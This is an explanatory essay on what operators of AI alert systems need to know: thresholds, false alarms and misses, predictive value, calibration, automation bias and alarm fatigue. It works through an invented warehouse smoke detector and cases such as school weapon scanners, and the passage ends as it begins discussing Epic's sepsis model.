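# What operators of AI alert systems should be told about each alert and about the system

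## How an AI alert reaches a person who must act on it

An AI alert system analyses a stream of data, such as video, heart rates or engine readings, and sends a message when part of it resembles a dangerous event. The operator is the person who receives the message and must decide what to do. Operators now include guards, nurses, school staff, ship crews and plant supervisors. Most have no training in machine learning, which these systems use to learn patterns from examples instead of following written rules.

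Organisations install such systems largely because people are poor at watching screens. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) notes that one person in a traditional monitoring centre follows dozens of video streams, and that attention drops after a fairly short time. Camera-based smoke detection is already widely used. In a camera maker's announcement carried by SecurityInfoWatch, *AI Camera Network Expands Wildfire Detection Across California*, an official of CAL FIRE, California's state fire agency, says that a network of more than 1,200 cameras alerted the agency to 3,600 fires in 2025, more than half of them before any emergency call.

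Operators can weigh an alert using only the information that others choose to give them. Transparency here means giving people the information about a system that they need for their task. An explanation is narrower because it covers only why the system produced one particular output.

### An invented warehouse

In this invented example, a logistics company runs a warehouse through the night, with household goods stored on high racks. Software from an outside firm analyses video from twenty ceiling cameras for smoke. One supervisor is in charge from 22:00 to 06:00. She knows the building well but has never been taught how the software works. At 02:13 her phone shows a message: "Possible smoke, camera 14, loading bay."

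### From the camera to the decision

The chain begins with sensor data. Camera 14 records the light from one part of the loading bay. It does not record heat, smell, or anything behind the racks or under a parked trailer. Some sensors also record only at intervals. The wildfire cameras described in Boise State Public Radio's *In Idaho's remote landscapes, AI powered cameras keep watch for wildfires* (2026) take a panoramic photograph every few minutes, and the system receives no data from the time in between.

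The model, the part of the software that has learned from thousands of labelled pictures, next draws boxes around patches that resemble smoke or fire. It gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, which shows how strongly the model's output indicates smoke or fire. The software then combines the box scores into one score for the whole image. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, compares three ways of doing so. The simplest takes the highest score, so three faint patches at 0.30 each give 0.30. Another lets weak evidence add up. It subtracts each score from 1, multiplies the results together (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and subtracts the product from 1, which gives about 0.66 for the same picture. A third ignores any box that covers less than a thousandth of the image. Whichever rule the provider picks, the image's score is not a probability.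 A score of 0.66 does not mean that 66 in 100 such alerts would turn out to be smoke.

The system then compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to send an alert. If the warehouse's threshold is 0.55, scores of 0.56 and 0.97 produce identical alerts, and a score of 0.54 produces none. Real systems often add further tests. Dumitru and Spînu's system requires a score of 0.40 for fire and a stricter 0.55 for smoke, because grey surfaces, clouds and steam are often mistaken for smoke. A patch must also fill between 0.3 and 85 per cent of the frame, have a plausible colour and persist over several consecutive frames, and the operator is not told about patches that fail any of these tests.

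The supervisor's text message is shorter still. It gives the type of event, the camera and the place, but leaves out the score and how long the patch had been there. Many systems also hold back repeat alerts for the same spot during a "cooldown" to avoid flooding the recipient. Nobody has told the supervisor about the cooldown. If she gets no more alerts in the next five minutes, the smoke may have cleared, or the cooldown may still be running.

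Different installations send alerts to different people. In Jackson Hole, according to Wyoming Public Media's *AI wildfire detection cameras in Jackson act as modern fire towers* (2026), the alert goes to a dispatch centre, where a person verifies it before responders hear of it. The Idaho images go to a command centre in California for the same purpose. *Wildfire Smoke Detection System* (2023) describes a similar arrangement, in which staff on duty check the video and the platform then alerts field crews by text, app or voice call. These crews receive alerts that a person has already checked. The warehouse has no dispatch centre, so its supervisor is the first person to assess the alert, though its message could be worded the same as a verified one.

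Finally, she can open the live picture, walk to the bay, clear the building, call the fire service or dismiss the alert. If she walks over and finds steam from a floor-cleaning machine, the provider would want to know, but will find out only if somebody records it and sends it back. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes the general problem in *Information Flow* (2024). Deployers lack information about how a system was made, while developers lack information about where it ends up and may make inaccurate claims about their products as a result.

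### Four outcomes

Every case the system examines ends in one of four ways. The counts in the table come from Ranadive, Kim and colleagues' test of their own commercial smoke detector on 41,134 images from outdoor cameras (*Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires*, 2022).

| | Smoke in the image | No smoke in the image |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Hit: 10,690 | False alarm: 2,205 |
| **No alert** | Miss: 1,234 | Correct silence: 27,005 |

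The detector missed about 10 per cent of the images with smoke and raised a false alarm on about 7.5 per cent of those without. How often an alert is right also depends on how common smoke is. Smoke was in 29 per cent of these images, and it is far rarer than that in any loading bay.

An operator does not see all four outcomes. The supervisor can sort alerts into hits and false alarms by going to look, but it is harder to tell a miss from a correct silence because the phone does not ring in either case. This is one source of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid against other evidence, or to stop looking because the aid is silent. People mostly discover correct silences by accident. Santa Barbara Independent's *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early* describes a case in which a person mistook a thick bank of sea cloud for smoke, and the team checked the cameras and found that the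 software had correctly not flagged it.

The same blind spot affects what organisations claim. About a month after the Jackson Hole cameras went up, a deputy fire chief told Wyoming Public Media that there had been no false alerts and that the only alert so far had been for a real grass fire. One alert is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and it gives no information about fires the system missed.

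The miss rate also depends on whether one counts images or smoke events, because a detector that fails on one image may succeed on the next, once the smoke has grown. Ranadive and colleagues report that over two months in 2022 their system eventually detected all 869 smoke events, 60.5 per cent of them within a minute of the start and 86.9 per cent within five minutes. They do not explain how they compiled the list of events, which could hardly include a small fire that neither the cameras nor anyone else noticed. In the warehouse, where the cardboard is dry, a delay of more than five minutes might be as bad as a miss.

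### Moving the threshold

The system scores each picture for smoke and alerts the supervisor when the score passes a threshold. Most pictures with smoke score higher than most pictures without it, but a thin wisp of smoke may score lower than a cloud of steam. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more of the wisps but also causes more false alarms from steam, and raising it has the opposite effect.

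Sandireddy tested two publicly available detectors on 4,306 images. With a threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3 per cent of the images with fire or smoke and raised false alarms on 0.7 per cent of the rest. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 reduced its misses to 4.3 per cent but increased its false alarms to 2.4 per cent. The other detector missed only 8.4 per cent at 0.5. Telling a deployer only that the threshold is 0.5 is therefore of little use, because one product can miss about twice as many fires as another at the same setting.

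A better way to set the threshold is to start from an acceptable miss rate. One collects images known to contain fire or smoke, ranks them by score, and sets the threshold so that only the accepted share falls below it. For a 5 per cent miss rate, this gave thresholds of 0.277 for one detector and 0.420 for the other. Lowering the miss rate to 1 per cent raised the false alarm rate to between 6.7 and 21.9 per cent, depending on the detector and the scoring rule. Some images of fire or smoke had a score of 0.00 because the model had drawn no box on them, so only a system that raised the alarm for every image would catch them.

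The 5 per cent miss rate is also an average over all kinds of fire. The rate was higher, at more than 8 per cent, for images with smoke but no visible flame, which is a weakness in a system meant for early warning. These results come from two detectors and one collection of still images, so the exact figures will not apply to a warehouse.

Video partly eases the trade-off between false alarms and missed fires, because the software can wait to see whether a suspected patch of fire or smoke persists. When Dumitru and Spînu added their confirmation tests, false alarms fell from 13 of 25 harmless clips to 1, while detections fell only from 24 of 24 fire and smoke clips to 23. With so few clips, these rates are rough, but the drop in false alarms is too large to attribute to chance.

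Somebody still has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one fire. *Wildfire Smoke Detection System* accepts some false alarms in order to catch more fires, but notes that an increase adds significantly to the workload of the staff who check them. In the warehouse, the provider or the employer makes this choice, probably months before the night in question, and the supervisor who deals with the consequences may not know that a choice was made.

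### Who needs to know what

Much of the technical work on explaining AI has served people quite unlike the night supervisor. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), based on interviews in organisations, found that engineers and data scientists were the main users of explanations of single outputs, which helped them check models before release. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) argues that one should always ask for whom a system is interpretable, and divides people by role. In its terms, which differ a little from those used here, an "operator" handles the system and may pass on everything or only a summary to an "executor", who decides, and the night supervisor is both.

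| Role | In the warehouse | Task | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The night supervisor | Decide what to do, within a minute or two | What and where, how seriously to take it, what she may do |
| Provider | The software firm | Correct and improve the system | Scores, missed fires, what people found on site |
| Deployer | The logistics company | Choose a product, agree its settings, staff the night shift | Error rates in similar buildings, conditions of use |
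| Auditor | An inspector or accident investigator | Test claims, reconstruct events | Test records, logs, settings and software versions |
| Affected person | Warehouse staff, a driver asleep in his cab | Get out in time; later, ask what went wrong | That the system exists, what an alarm means, whom to ask |

Giving everyone the fullest version would not solve the problem, because the rigorous documentation that auditors and regulators ask for may conflict with the simplicity that end users want (*Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, 2025). An investigator needs something like an aircraft's flight recorder, a comparison made in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021), which presents a draft engineering standard on transparency. The draft sets separate scales, from 0 to 5, for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, investigators and lawyers, so a system can score well for one group and badly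 for another. It also requires the information to be honest and in a form meaningful to the recipient, which a log of ten thousand scores would be for the investigator but not for the supervisor at 02:13.

Affected people are the easiest to forget because they may never see an alert. NTIA notes that they may not even know an AI system is in use. The driver in his cab depends on the supervisor's judgement, which in turn depends on what she read in the message. Some of these roles also have legal definitions that carry duties. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) matches a similar set of groups to the EU's AI Act.

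### The system and the single alert

Some of the operator's information is about the system as a whole, such as its miss rate, the buildings where the provider tested it, and the things it tends to confuse with smoke. The rest is about a single alert, such as its score, the part of the image that triggered it, and whether anyone has checked it. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction between explanations of a system's output and explanations of the process behind it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* also separates outcome-based from process-based explanations.

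The supervisor can learn facts about the system in training, because they change slowly. Facts about the alert do not exist until it arrives, so she has to absorb them while deciding whether to wake the driver. She needs both, because a low false-alarm rate across all customers does not show whether camera 14 is pointing at steam, and a sharp picture of a grey patch does not show how often such patches turn out to be smoke.

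People who depend on AI systems ask for information about the system as well as about its individual outputs. *Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter on machine-learning engineering, describes a study of what radiologists wanted to know about an AI system that reads medical images. They asked questions that an explanation of a single output would not have answered: how the system compared with human experts, what it found difficult, what data it had learned from and whether it had information that they lacked.

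Starting from people's questions is an established approach in the design of explanations. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) sorts users' needs in this way, with questions about a system's performance, about why it did not give a different answer, and about what one can do with its output. The night supervisor's needs come down to four:

1. Is this alert likely to be right? The answer combines the system's record, above all its predictive value (the share of alerts that are true), with whatever is known about this alert.
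2. Why did the system raise it? This concerns the single alert, and the answer may help her to recognise the floor-cleaning machine from her desk.
3. Does the system work here? A provider may have tested it thoroughly, but in other buildings, by daylight or with different cameras.
4. What may I do? The software cannot settle this one. It depends on whether a colleague has already checked the alert, and on whether her employer lets her clear the building without asking anyone first.

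## Trusting an alert too much or too little

The night supervisor could evacuate the building because of steam from a floor-cleaning machine. She could also dismiss an alert about a real fire because the last four alerts were caused by steam. Research on automated warnings, much of it older than today's AI, shows that the same piece of information about the system can prevent one of these mistakes and encourage the other.

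### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley defined the two problems in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They write that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because whoever balanced false alarms against misses did not consider the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all the cases the system examines. A threshold that gives tolerable results on test images can produce almost only false alarms in a loading bay, where smoke is far rarer. The supervisor's distrust would then be a reasonable response to a setting she did not choose. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers introduce automation without due regard for its effect on the people who work with it. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

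*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the point of installing them.

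Lee and See explain such cases partly by trust, which they distinguish from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the system will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is her behavior, which trust influences, along with workload, self-confidence and lack of time. The supervisor might have little trust in the software and still clear the building at every alert because she has no time to look for herself.

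Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust may lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse. A single level of trust is rarely enough. Suppose half the alerts from camera 3, above a quiet aisle, are right, but only one in twenty from camera 14, in a loading bay where cleaners' machines give off steam. A supervisor who trusts all alerts equally will take those from the aisle too lightly and those from the loading bay too seriously, even if her trust is about right on average. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust follows such differences in capability, and "specificity" for whether it attaches to a particular function and a particular moment. For example, camera 14 might deserve more trust once the cleaners have gone home.

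People base their trust on different kinds of information, which Lee and See sort into performance (how reliably the system has worked), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Reputation and gossip also affect trust. If a colleague on the day shift says that the smoke system gives false alarms, the supervisor may distrust it before she has received an alert. Trust based on only one kind of information tends to be fragile, so an operator who knows only the system's recent record may stop trusting the system after one bad week.

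### Acting on an alert and relaxing without one

An alert system affects people's behaviour even while it sends nothing. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alert arrives, from reliance, which is relaxing while no alert arrives, as when the supervisor does her paperwork instead of watching the cameras. Since "reliance" usually means acting on whatever the system reports, "relying on silence" is a clearer name for the second response.

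The distinction goes back to a 2001 experiment reported in Meyer's *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*. Students made visual judgements in a task resembling the control of a production plant, helped by an indicator that sometimes gave a warning. Meyer varied how valid the warnings were and how close the indicator was to the thing being judged. The students partly adjusted to the warnings' validity, but kept responding to non-valid ones throughout the experiment. Meyer concluded that trust in a warning system may have two dimensions, one for how people respond to a warning and one for how they respond when there is none.

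False alarms and misses should affect different responses, because false alarms mostly lower the chance that an alert is right, while misses mostly raise the chance of a real problem when there is no alert. In Ranadive and colleagues' test of their outdoor smoke detector, 83 per cent of its 12,895 alerts were right, and 4.4 per cent of the 28,239 images without an alert contained smoke. With 1,000 more false alarms, only 77 per cent of the alerts would have been right, while the share of images without an alert that contained smoke would have risen only to 4.5 per cent. With 1,000 more misses instead, that share would have risen to 7.6 per cent, and 81 per cent of the alerts would still have been right. An operator who learned perfectly from experience would respond to extra false alarms by acting less readily on alerts, and to extra misses by watching the cameras more.

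Operators notice false alarms much more readily than misses. They can therefore keep trusting a system whose failures are mostly misses for much longer than one whose failures are mostly false alarms, even if the misses are more dangerous.

The two responses may also influence each other. If many alerts turn out to be steam, the supervisor may decide that the software is generally unreliable and start watching the cameras herself, even though it has never missed a fire. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (2018) compared the effects of false alarms and misses. Participants screened simulated baggage, some with an aid prone to false alarms and some with an aid prone to misses. Those with the miss-prone aid were faster to answer that a target was present. This fits Meyer's distinction, because an aid that warns sparingly is more often right when it does warn. But the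 study found no general difference between the effects of false alarms and misses on speed or accuracy, which counts against a rule that false alarms always do more harm. The result may not transfer to the warehouse, because a screener has to judge each bag, whereas the supervisor can stop looking at the cameras altogether.

### Errors of omission and commission

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both ways of depending too much on an aid. They compared students' errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in a red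 zone. Half the students also had the aid, a display that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the display could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of these on average (2.44 of six), while students without it missed 3 per cent (0.18 of six). Missing an event because the aid did not announce it is an error of omission. On six other occasions the aid recommended an action that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed the wrong recommendation 65 per cent of the time on average (3.92 of six). Following an aid against other evidence, or without checking it, is an error of commission. Only one student made no errors of commission, and nearly a quarter of the group made all six.

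The aid improved the total score. Skitka's NASA report gives an average of 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events with the aid and 83.68 without it. The 1999 abstract reports that students without the aid out-performed the others, which is true of the six events that the aid failed to announce. An employer could not tell from the total alone whether the aid had made the work safer, because that would depend on what the aid failed to announce. In the warehouse, somebody else has to notice the fires that the software misses.

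The students made these errors even though they underrated the aid. It announced 94 per cent of events, and 94 per cent of its recommendations were right, but on average the students put both figures at about 82 per cent or slightly less. They still followed it rather than gauges that they knew to be accurate. Students who thought that the aid took over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. They gave their estimates and views after the task, so it is unclear whether this belief came before the errors or after them.

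Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit's alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The pilots had been told beforehand that they could check five other indicators of fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, yet they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

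Skitka suggests several causes in the same article. People prefer whatever takes the least mental effort. They also tend to work less hard on a shared task, and may treat a computer as a colleague who is doing part of it. Or they may treat it as an authority that knows better. Aviation Today adds that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the machine. Even someone who checks an alert may be influenced by it. After reading "Possible smoke", the supervisor could open the live picture and mistake a grey patch for smoke because she expects to see it.

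*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, finds that both experts and beginners monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. The night supervisor works under these conditions, dealing with lorries, staff and deliveries as well as alerts.

Telling people about the problem helped with only one kind of error. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka varied the training, whether students worked alone or in pairs, and whether the word "Verify" appeared beside each recommendation. Students taught about errors of omission and commission followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. Those told only that they must check every recommendation followed 3.31, which was not a statistically reliable reduction from the usual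 training. Neither a partner nor the word "Verify" made a measurable difference. None of these measures reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

This difference makes sense, because a recommendation prompts people to check, and they get no such prompt when the system stays silent. Students in a laboratory have less at stake than a supervisor with a possible fire, so the percentages will not apply directly to the warehouse. Still, adding "please verify" to the warehouse's text messages looks like a weak safeguard against false alarms, and it cannot help when the system misses a fire and sends no message.

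### Trust after a visible mistake

People who see an aid fail may become too wary of it. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which students judged whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. This kind of reaction is often called algorithm aversion, in which people turn away from an algorithm because they have seen it err, even where it would do better than they would.

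When Dzindolet and colleagues explained why the aid might err, students trusted it more and relied on it more. This corrected an unfair judgement if the aid was reliable, but they found that the explanation increased trust and reliance "even when the trust was unwarranted".

An operator can know why a system makes errors without knowing how often it makes them. If the provider tells the supervisor that the software can mistake steam for smoke, each false alarm becomes easier to excuse, but she still does not know whether one alert in two is false or nineteen in twenty. The explanation would be more useful if it helped her judge which alerts are more likely to be false. If she also knows that a cleaning machine is running under camera 14, she can doubt an alert from that camera more without losing confidence in one from camera 3.

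### Alarm fatigue at sea

At work, distrust can build up over thousands of alarms. When alarms are frequent and seldom useful, people's response to them weakens, which is called alarm fatigue. Lloyd's Register, which assesses ships against technical standards, examined this in *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026), using more than 40 million alarm-related events from 11 vessels. It concluded that most of the alarms had little operational value.

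Marine Link's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) reports that fewer than half the vessels studied met a recommended limit of 30 alarms an hour. Some cruise ships had up to 2,600 alarms in a day, or roughly one every 33 seconds. The highest peak was 4,691 alarms in ten minutes, nearly eight a second and far more than any crew could read. On ships with unattended machinery spaces, where crew may have to leave their beds to deal with an alarm, alarms disrupted 63 per cent of rest periods.

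Crews responded by silencing alarms without acknowledging them, or by physically bypassing the alarm circuits. Silencing an alarm stops the noise but leaves no sign that anybody has dealt with the cause. Bypassing is more serious because the circuit will also stay quiet in a real emergency, perhaps during the watch of somebody who does not know about the bypass. Marine Link gives no figure for how often crews did either. A crew member who ignores an alarm from a faulty sensor may be right about that alarm but still be forming a habit that will be dangerous when a later alarm is real.

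Crews were also poor at estimating how many alarms they received. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* describes a large cruise ship that averaged 105 alarms an hour, while its engineering officers estimated 22. Students in Skitka's experiment similarly underestimated how often their aid was right. Even operators who use a system every day can misjudge it, so their impressions are a poor substitute for records.

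A trial on one cruise ship cut alarms by almost half in six months. According to Marine Link, engineers corrected valve installations, replaced faulty sensors and adjusted existing equipment. Lloyd's Register's analysis also found that dealing with the ten most frequent alarms could reduce the total alarm load by nearly 40 per cent. None of these repairs required persuading the crew to trust the alarms. When a system sends too many useless alerts, telling operators honestly about its weaknesses may help them cope, but it doesn't reduce their workload.

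These were mostly conventional alarms, which sound when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. People probably respond to AI alarms in the same way. A person who has got up three times in a night for nothing is likely to be slower the fourth time, whether a pressure switch or a machine-learning model triggered the alarm. The alarm rates do not carry over to AI, and the repairs carry over only in part. An engineer can often trace a false pressure alarm to a particular sensor and replace it. If an AI smoke detector mistakes steam for smoke, there may be no broken part. The provider may have to retrain the model, add further confirmation tests, or raise the threshold and accept more missed fires. A software update can also suddenly change the errors the system makes, so an operator's trust or distrust may be based on a version no longer in use.

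*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 peer-reviewed studies and described research on automation bias in modern AI-driven workplaces as still limited. The older experiments are reasonable evidence that people will make both kinds of error with AI alerts, but much weaker evidence of how often a supervisor using a particular product will make them.

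### Why transparency should not aim at higher trust

It is sometimes right to raise an operator's trust. If the warehouse's software were accurate and the supervisor ignored it because of gossip, evidence of its record should make her trust it more, and that would make the building safer. But a provider that aimed to raise trust, rather than to inform operators accurately, would have just as much reason to publish a reassuring explanation of a bad system. Dzindolet and colleagues' results suggest that such an explanation could raise her trust. She would then be more likely to act on false alarms and less likely to watch for fires the software misses.

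Getting operators to trust the system less is no better as a general goal. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for low scorers. They suggest that more trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do, but say this needs more research. A blanket warning not to trust the system would also make operators slower to act on true alerts.

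What an operator says about her trust does not reliably predict what she will do, either. The pilots stated a sensible rule about engine fires after most of them had broken it, and Skitka's students followed an aid even though they underrated it. A questionnaire that finds high trust among supervisors does not show whether they would notice steam in the picture before clearing the building.

The right response also depends on how much time and disruption each action involves, so the supervisor can be right to act at once on an alert she thinks is probably false. If one alert in twenty from camera 14 is true and the walk to the loading bay takes three minutes, checking all twenty takes an hour in total, spread over many nights, and finds one fire. That is well worth doing, although she should expect to find steam each time. The same odds might not justify clearing the building before she has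 looked, unless smoke were spreading or she could not reach the bay safely.

The same holds when her phone is silent. Suppose the software rarely raises a false alarm but often misses smoke behind parked trailers. She should then act quickly on every message and still walk past the trailers during the night. Her employer could not get her to do both by raising or lowering her overall trust in the system.

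## How likely an alert is to be right

To decide how drastically to respond to an alert, the supervisor needs to know the chance that smoke is really there. This is the predictive value, the share of alerts that are true. A provider may instead publish how many fires its software catches and how rarely it mistakes a harmless scene for a fire. Both figures can be excellent even when nearly every alert is false.

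### From error rates to predictive value

Three quantities determine the predictive value. Sensitivity, s, is the share of real events that trigger an alert. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless cases that trigger one anyway. The base rate, b, is the share of real events among all the cases the system examines. A case picked at random is a real event with an alert with probability s·b, and a harmless case with an alert with probability f·(1 − b). Every alert is one or the other, so:

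predictive value = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose the software examines a million short clips from buildings like the warehouse, and 100 of them show real smoke, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. It raises an alert for 95 per cent of the clips with smoke and for 1 per cent of those without. That makes 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.94 per cent of the alerts are true, or about 1 in 106.

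The provider could truthfully advertise this product as 99 per cent accurate, because it classifies 989,996 of the million clips correctly. A broken system that never raised an alert would be even more accurate, at 99.99 per cent. The false-positive rate is just as easy to misread. The product raises alerts on 1 per cent of the harmless clips, and 99 in 100 of its alerts are false, but somebody who hears "1 per cent false alarms" may conclude that nearly all the alerts are real.

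When events are this rare, catching more of them barely changes the predictive value. If the software caught all 100 fires, 0.99 per cent of its alerts would be true. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent instead would raise the share to 8.7 per cent.

The formula also shows that a detector's alerts can be right far less often in use than in testing if smoke is rare. In testing, Ranadive and colleagues' outdoor detector was right in 83 per cent of its alerts. With the same error rates and smoke in 1 image in 10,000, about 1 alert in 840 would be right.

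A human check can raise the share of alerts that are true a good deal. Suppose the logistics company paid a remote monitoring centre to review every clip before an alert reached the supervisor, and the centre's staff passed on 98 per cent of the true alerts and 5 per cent of the false ones.

| | With smoke | Without smoke | Share with smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clips | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
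| Alerts from the software | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| Alerts passed on after the check | 93 | 500 | 16% |

The staff would wrongly dismiss about two real fires, so seven in a hundred would go unreported instead of five, but the supervisor would get about 600 messages instead of 10,000. She would also need to know that staff had checked each alert, because the same message would have a 1 in 106 chance of being right without the check and roughly a 1 in 6 chance with it.

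### How likely is likely enough

A simple rule gives the point at which an alert that is probably false becomes worth acting on. Let p be the chance that the alert is real. If the supervisor acts and there is no fire, she causes a cost F, such as lost work and delayed lorries. If she does nothing and there is a fire, the cost is M. On average, acting costs (1 − p)·F and doing nothing costs p·M. Acting is the better choice when (1 − p)·F is smaller than p·M, which is the same as:

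p > F / (F + M)

If ignoring a real fire is 50 times as bad as clearing the building for nothing, the supervisor should clear it when the chance of fire exceeds 1/51, or just under 2 per cent. The supervisor should therefore clear the building for a checked alert, which has a 16 per cent chance of being right, but only open the live picture for an unchecked one, which has a 0.94 per cent chance. If opening the live picture is a hundredth as bad as a needless evacuation, it is worth doing whenever the chance of fire exceeds about 1 in 5,000.

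The figure of 50 is invented, and the result is sensitive to it. An unchecked alert would justify immediate evacuation if a missed fire were more than about 105 times as bad as a needless evacuation. A company whose drivers sleep in their cabs might well judge a missed fire to be that bad. The rule also ignores delay. If the picture is too dark to be useful, the supervisor has to walk to the bay, and any real fire grows in the meantime. Needless evacuations may also make people slower to leave the next time, so their harm goes beyond one night's lost work.

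A supervisor cannot weigh all this at 02:13, so the employer should weigh the consequences in advance and tell the supervisor what to do. For example, the instruction could be to open the picture for every alert and to clear the building at once if the alert has been checked.

### Why a 99 per cent score can mean a 1 per cent chance

Some systems show the operator a confidence score, which is easy to mistake for the chance that the alert is right. When software at Kenwood High School in Maryland mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, its reported confidence was 90 per cent.

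A confidence score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often outputs with that score are right. If the scores are calibrated, about 80% of clips with a score of 0.8 contain smoke. A provider can check this by grouping test clips with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share of its clips that contain smoke.

*Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* (2026) checks the calibration of a model meant to warn hospital staff that a patient is getting out of bed. The study divided recordings from wearable motion sensors into 7,978 short windows, of which about 2 per cent showed a bed exit. The scores were close to calibrated overall. In the highest-scoring group, the average score was 0.985 and 99.3 per cent of the windows were bed exits. But few windows had scores in the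 middle of the range, where the study placed its trial alarm thresholds of 0.20 to 0.70, so there was little evidence of how often a window with a score of 0.5 showed a bed exit.

A finding that a system is well calibrated applies only to the mix of cases it was tested on. Developers often use data in which events are far more common than in everyday life, because a model learns little about smoke from a million clips if only 100 show any. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025), a review of AI tools for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, lists such balancing among the features of a dataset that strongly influence a tool's performance figures.

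Suppose the provider calibrated its scores on clips of which half showed smoke, and a clip from camera 14 now scores 99 per cent. The easiest way to correct the score is to use odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

1. A score of 99 per cent corresponds to odds of 99 to 1.
2. In the test data, the odds of smoke before anyone looked at the clip were 1 to 1, so the evidence in the picture multiplied them by 99.
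3. In the warehouse, the odds before anyone looks are 1 to 9,999.
4. Multiplying these by 99 gives 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101, which is a chance of 1 in 102.

The supervisor would see "99 per cent" for an alert with just under a 1 per cent chance of being right. An alert with a score of 99.6 would have a chance of about 2.4 per cent, enough to pass the evacuation threshold in the example above. The two scores look nearly identical on a phone, but the second alert is about two and a half times as likely to be right.

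This correction works only if the base rate is the only relevant difference between the warehouse and the test data. The model must respond to smoke and steam in the warehouse much as it did in the test data, and with unfamiliar inputs it may not. The provider should build the arithmetic into the software rather than leave it to the supervisor. If the provider does not know the local base rate well enough to make the correction, it would do better to leave the percentage out of the message.

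### Weapon scanners in Baltimore's schools

Weapon scanners at school entrances have the same problem with rare events. Evolv, whose advertising claims drew action from US regulators, sells scanners that use AI to detect weapons as people walk through. Six Baltimore high schools tried them for a few months. According to Baltimore Fishbowl's *Baltimore City considers new weapons detection system for all public high schools*, the system made more than 73,000 scans and raised more than 17,500 alerts, ten of which led to a weapon.

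The school district's communications director described the ten cases as 1 per cent of the alerts. Ten in 17,500 is 0.06 per cent, or 1 in 1,750. The television station WMAR reported that staff found a real weapon less than 1 per cent of the time, which is true but leaves out how much less. Readers could spot the director's mistake only because the first article gave the counts as well as the percentage.

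The radio station WCBM later reported larger numbers from a presentation to city council members. The scanners processed about 14,000 entries each morning, and about 30 per cent of these, or some 4,200, triggered alerts. Most alerts came from harmless things such as laptops, glasses cases and water bottles. The station attributes these figures to a pilot programme, but at that pace the six schools would have passed 73,000 scans in less than six mornings, so the figures fit the later installation of 53 scanners in 27 high schools better. School officials said the scanners had detected no guns in the previous school year and one BB gun so far in the current one.

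A school might still reasonably use such a scanner, because a bag check is quick. If each check took half a minute, staff in the trial would have spent about fifteen hours on checks for every weapon found. Whether that is worthwhile also depends on how many weapons passed through without an alert, which these counts do not include, and on how the searches affect students. In WMAR's report, the district's chief operating officer calls Evolv "very transparent" about possible limitations, which the schools then experienced. A general warning about false alarms does not prepare a guard for thousands of them in a morning. The guard needs to know that the next alert will almost certainly be set off by a laptop, and why the bag should be opened anyway.

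### Epic's sepsis model and the case for local figures

Weapons and warehouse fires are very rare, but predictive values can be low even for a common danger. Sepsis, a reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

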